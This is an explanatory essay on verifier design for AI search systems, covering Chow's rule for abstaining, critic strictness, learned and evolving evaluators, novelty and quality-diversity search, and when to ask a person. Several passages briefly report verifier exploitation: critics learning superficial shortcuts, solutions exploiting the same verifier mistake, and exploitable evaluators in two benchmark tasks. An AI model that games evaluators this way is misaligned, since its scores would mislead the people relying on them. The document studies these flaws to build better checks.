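If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. This is a form of Chow's rule, which Aksu (2026) uses in *Maestro Order* to decide when an AI system should abstain or pass a question on.

If a reliable test comes before anyone acts, a wrong candidate costs only the price of the test, c. The candidate is then worth testing if

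q > c / V.

When a find is worth 100 tests, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify a test. A candidate with a 5% chance of being correct can therefore be well worth testing, even though nobody should act on it untested.

Some tests take far longer than others. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer can verify AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two small matrices in less than a thousandth of a second. Simulating a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours, and getting an early indication of how a charging method affects a battery's lifespan takes about four days.

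The value of q should describe the candidate at hand, since verifier precision can be much lower for unusual candidates than for the rest.

When a patient asks about a drug dose, an original answer is worth little more than a familiar one, and the patient may act on a wrong answer before a doctor sees it. The threshold for accepting an answer should therefore be high, and the system should refer the question to a person if no answer meets it. An unusual treatment idea can still be valuable in research, where a trial tests it before patients depend on it.

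In a search for a formal proof, wrong candidates only waste computation. A fallible judge that removed strange-looking proofs before Lean checked them would save little computation and might remove the proof that works.

A bad story wastes only a few minutes of its reader's time. There is no exact check for a story's quality, and a judge with fixed preferences may remove the most original drafts. The verifier should therefore reject only clear failures, such as a contradiction in the plot, and let the reader choose among several different stories.

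A research agenda is the hardest case because a good one is very valuable, testing one takes months or years, and the available judges are weak. A strict threshold on their verdicts would discard many good proposals and barely improve verifier precision. A funder could instead start several different projects with small pilot studies and expand those that produce results.

### How strict should a critic be?

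Suppose a generator has produced 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an expensive test identifies the good ones with certainty. A fallible critic screens the ideas before the test. A strict critic accepts 40% of good ideas and 2% of bad ones, while a lenient critic accepts 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones.

| Critic | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Tests needed | Tests per additional find |
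|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | about 20 | 24 | 6 |
| Lenient | 8 | 198 | 206 | 46 |
| None | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 397 |

Replacing the strict critic with the lenient one produces four more good ideas but requires 182 more tests, or about 46 per extra idea. Removing the critic then produces another two good ideas but requires 794 more tests, or 397 per extra idea.

How much to test depends on the value of a good idea. If a test costs $100, testing isn't worthwhile when a good idea is worth less than about $600. The strict critic is best between $600 and $4,600, and the lenient one is best between $4,600 and $39,700. Above that, testing everything is best.

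If a good idea is worth 30 tests, the strict critic would leave the researchers better off, because the lenient critic's four extra good ideas take 46 tests each. The lenient critic's overall average can mislead here because it is only about 26 tests per good idea.

The calculation depends on a very accurate later test. Without a later test, only 17% of the ideas the strict critic accepts are good, and only 4% of those the lenient critic accepts. If the test passed 1% of bad ideas, testing all 1,000 ideas would let through about ten good ones and ten bad ones. If the lenient critic screened the ideas first, and the test's errors were independent of the critic's, eight good ideas and two bad ones would get through. A critic can therefore be useful even when it is practical to test every idea, because it reduces the number of bad ideas that an imperfect test could pass by mistake.

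### Which verifier?

An exact checker is the first choice if one covers the property that matters. Aksu argues that the specification limits the checker's false acceptances, however strongly the generator is optimized to pass. If only a model can judge, Aksu suggests asking it to find a concrete flaw instead of rating quality. Lu and colleagues found that a judge from a different model family than the generator is usually better.

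If the real test is slow, a developer can train a critic to predict its result. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (*Verify Less, Evolve More*, 2026) did this for agents that improve machine learning programs, where each real test means training and evaluating a model. They collected about 28,000 proposed changes with their real results, and used most of them to train two Qwen critics. On 1,500 other examples, the critics predicted whether a change would improve the program, make no difference or make it worse. They were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, while the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, was right 46.6% of the time.

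The critics had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria, but could decide how much each criterion mattered. During reinforcement learning, their accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.7% with this list. Critics that could reason in any form learned superficial shortcuts, so their accuracy fell from 54.6% to 40.3%.

Better predictions led to moderately better programs. Gemini proposed 16 ideas at a time, and only the one with the most favourable verdicts was tested. Average scores across 11 areas were 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic and 41.5 with the smaller trained critic. The trained critic's largest gain over no critic was on language-model tasks, from 18.0 to 32.6, but an untrained critic of the same size scored 32.5 on them. Without those tasks, the trained critic's advantage over no critic shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.6.

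Bai and colleagues also tested a rule for when to distrust the critic. An idea got a real test if at least four of the critic's 16 verdicts on it disagreed with the majority. On the benchmark, this sent about 30% of ideas to a real test and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. The rule cannot catch the rest because the critic's verdicts on those ideas were wrong but consistent.

They then used the rule to train a model that proposes ideas. Only 36.3% of its ideas needed a real test, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training updates instead of 40. The smaller model's average score was 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every idea got a real test. The saving doesn't account for the critic's computation.

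A critic can also become less useful as the search succeeds. As programs get better, fewer changes improve them, so a critic can be right most of the time by always predicting failure. When Bai and colleagues kept training critics during a search by rewarding correct verdicts, the final program improved in only four of eight comparisons. A second method, which showed a copy of the critic the real scores and trained the critic to imitate the copy's reasoning, improved the final program in all eight.

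### Improving the evaluator during the search

A fixed critic can mislead a search that moves beyond the critic's training examples. Liu and colleagues trained a lightweight critic on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then let a search maximise the critic's score. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

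Their system, Janus, improves its evaluators as it goes:

1. A language model proposes designs and also writes small programs that predict how well a design will do.
2. Janus fits these evaluators to the real results so far and prefers those whose top few picks include the best designs.
3. The evaluators help decide which designs get a real test.
4. Only designs that pass the real test can become parents of later ones.
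5. Each real result changes the weight of the evaluators that recommended the design.

For step 3, Janus gives each design a priority of

w₁ × v × s + w₂ × v × u + w₃ × n,

where v is the predicted chance that the design is valid, s its predicted quality, u the evaluators' uncertainty and n its distance from the groups of designs found so far. The w's are weights. The last term lets an unfamiliar design earn a test despite a modest predicted score. Designs must still clear a minimum predicted quality first, so Janus also sends an occasional design to the real test without ranking it, in case all the evaluators are wrong about that kind.

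On five scientific and engineering tasks, Janus needed an average of 59.1% fewer real tests to reach 99% of the improvement that the same kind of search achieved without the evaluators. The reduction ranged from 17% for an optical device (40 tests instead of 48) to 83% for planning deliveries of perishable goods (5 instead of 29). These figures are rough because each task had only three runs. On the two tasks where the researchers kept the original evaluators fixed, the final improvement was 13% smaller on one and 34% smaller on the other.

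### When to check, and where to set the threshold

Learned verifiers often discard promising partial solutions, so it is safer to stop a candidate early only for a fault that no continuation can repair, such as a broken rule. Judgements about promise can wait until the idea is complete, but should come before resource-intensive testing. Bai and colleagues used their critics at this stage.

To set the threshold, a developer needs to know the verifier's error rates. In *Maestro Order*, Aksu proposes estimating them continuously from cases where the truth becomes known, including human spot checks, and giving a verifier less weight when it can no longer tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Aksu tests the design only in simulation, so these rules rest more on argument than on evidence.

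Aksu also recommends rejecting a candidate when the checker crashes or times out. This is sensible for medical answers, but in a search for unusual solutions, the strangest candidates may be the most likely to crash a checker built for ordinary ones. In that case, a developer should record these failures separately and rerun some of them.

### How many candidates?

The example with 1,000 ideas assumed a fixed pool. If new ideas are very easy to generate and tests are scarce, a strict critic does better. With 100 tests, the strict critic could screen about 4,200 ideas and find 17 good ones, while the lenient one would run out of tests after 485 ideas and find about four. But if the strict critic rejects every good idea of an unfamiliar kind, all 17 will be of familiar kinds.

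Generating more candidates also produces more lucky scores. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined systems that search for the best way to combine several calls to a language model. They scored each combination on a small set of competition problems and picked the best. On new problems, the winners' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, compared with about five for a majority vote. The researchers recommend a short first test for every candidate and a longer one for the top 20%, which they estimate requires half as much testing as giving every candidate the longer test. The stopping rules described earlier also apply when a fallible score decides the winner.

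A developer can also start several searches and stop the weak ones. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search set-ups on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using 3.1 million model outputs. A run's score predicted its final score only weakly after a tenth of the run, but quite well by the halfway point.

The best schedule started 12 runs and kept five a quarter of the way through, two at halfway and one at three-quarters. It used as much compute as five full runs and reached an average score of 85.8%, compared with 84.5% for five different set-ups run to the end. Starting 17 runs and keeping only one after the first quarter gave 84.9%, so discarding too many runs too early lost most of the benefit.

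### Searching for novelty

Settings such as α can preserve variety during training, and a developer can also stop using the verifier's score to guide a search. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this second approach with simulated robots navigating a maze. The usual method selects the robots that end up closest to the goal. But a dead end may lie close to the goal, while the right path first leads away from it. The score then does not reward the intermediate steps that a solution needs.

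Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. Its novelty is its average distance from the k nearest final positions, among those of the current robots and an archive of earlier novel ones:

novelty(x) = [dist(x, y₁) + … + dist(x, y_k)] / k.

Novelty search checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop. On a hard maze, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for selection by distance to the goal and four for random selection.

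This success depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could reach endless new places outside the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selection by distance did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. A language model presents a similar problem, because it can write endless text that is different but useless. Novelty search therefore needs a measure of difference that counts only meaningful changes.

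*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful a progress score is for working out how to reach it. This is a reason to ignore such scores in early research, when nobody knows what the intermediate steps look like. However, the task in the paper's maze experiment is very simple, and the argument provides no way to recognise useful novelty in a research field.

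### Quality-diversity archives

A quality-diversity archive still scores candidates on the objective, but compares each one only with similar candidates. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into cells. Each new robot competes only with the current occupant of its cell, and the faster one stays. A slow, tall robot therefore survives if no robot of similar height and weight is faster, and changes to it may later produce a robot faster than the current fastest.

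AlphaEvolve's population also keeps several approaches, but MAP-Elites guarantees that its solutions differ, though only in the chosen features. Some cells may stay empty because no solution fits them or the search never finds one. The verifier's mistakes also remain, and solutions that exploit the same mistake can score highest in every cell.

An archive can help even in a short search. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), runs of only 30 candidates filled 15 to 20 archive cells, which was enough to stop the system from repeatedly refining one design. But an archive can grow without becoming more varied. *QD-Rec* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each new entry was novel, and its archive kept growing, but the average distance between entries barely changed after about 100 evaluations.

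Larger comparisons give conflicting results on whether archives justify their added complexity. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the full OpenEvolve design, with an archive and several separate populations, ranked last. The best fixed set-up changed the leading program 80% of the time and a random earlier one 20%. Its advantage over always changing the leading program was not significant after correction for the number of set-ups tested. Gideoni and colleagues found that a simple method that builds on random earlier programs matched or beat a complex evolutionary system on six of nine mathematical problems. On one problem, stating the task better improved the result far more than any search method had.

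Tanveer (2026) makes the opposite case in *LEVI*. LEVI starts with deliberately different programs and keeps weak ones if they are distinct. A small model makes about 90% of the changes. Occasionally, a larger model sees the best programs from several families and has to write one that belongs to none of them. LEVI had the best score on six of seven computer systems tasks, at 3.3 to 6.7 times lower cost than the published runs of other systems. Oved and colleagues found exploitable evaluators in two of the seven tasks, Cloudcast and transaction scheduling, so the small leads there need checking.

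The disagreement may come from how the systems fill their archives, since OpenEvolve starts from a single program and LEVI from many. The tasks and models also differed, so no experiment has settled this. A developer could start with a simple search that sometimes returns to a random earlier candidate, and add an archive if the search keeps producing the same design.

The amount of exploration can also change over time. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that sets the chance of exploring to

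0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G),

where G is a running average of squared recent improvements (a tiny constant is omitted here). When progress stops, G falls to zero and the chance rises to 70%. But even steady improvements of 10% per step lower it only to about 65%. Results were worse when the researchers fixed the chance at 30%, which may show that more exploration helped and not that adjusting it did.

### What to do with rejects

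Rejected candidates still carry information. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an archive that records the code and result of every attempt, including failed ones. *CoEvoP&R* (2026), on computer chip layout, stores the reasons for failures and adds them to later prompts so that the model doesn't repeat the same mistakes. When AdaEvolve stops making progress, a language model reads the recent failures and suggests a different approach. In the study's comparison, removing this step lowered performance the most on both tasks. On a circle-packing problem, the score fell from 2.63 to 2.52.

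These systems learn from correct rejections, but mistaken rejections are harder to find. In the example, the lenient critic rejects 794 ideas, of which only two are good. Testing 50 of them at random would have about a 12% chance of finding at least one good idea. Retesting is more efficient when it focuses on rejects that received conflicting verdicts from the critic or that look unlike anything accepted so far. A developer can also give the critic unusual ideas that have worked elsewhere but were not in its training data, and count how many it rejects. It should also be possible to correct the recorded reasons for failure, because one mistaken entry can steer the generator away from a good method for the rest of the search.

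### When to ask a person

Asking a person is worthwhile when the expected harm from an error exceeds the cost of the review. If a person would catch any error and the review costs r, this means

(1 − q) × L > r.

If a review costs $10 and a wrong answer costs $1,000, a person should review every answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Disagreement among a critic's verdicts on the same answer is a cheap way to find such answers, but random checks are also needed to catch errors when the verdicts agree.

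A person also has to judge questions that the verifier doesn't address, such as whether a formal theorem states what its author meant. Experts have little time, so a system should filter out obvious failures first. But experts should give their own opinion before they see the model's verdict.

The table matches these settings to common situations.

| Situation | Verifier | Threshold | Candidates and variety | Role of people |
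|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | Trusted sources and an independent judge | Very high, with the option to abstain | Few candidates, little need for variety | Handle uncertain cases |
| Search for a formal proof | Proof checker | Accept whatever passes, with no critic in front | As many varied attempts as the budget allows | Check the statement and the literature |
| Design with slow tests | Critic that learns from real results, then the real test | Set by the value of a find, measured in tests | Many ideas, with some tests reserved for unusual ones | Define the goal and examine surprising results |
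| Story | Check of basic requirements | Low | Several clearly different drafts | Choose the best |
| Research agenda | Independent reviewers, then pilot studies | Low at first, higher as results arrive | Several different projects | Decide what is worth pursuing |
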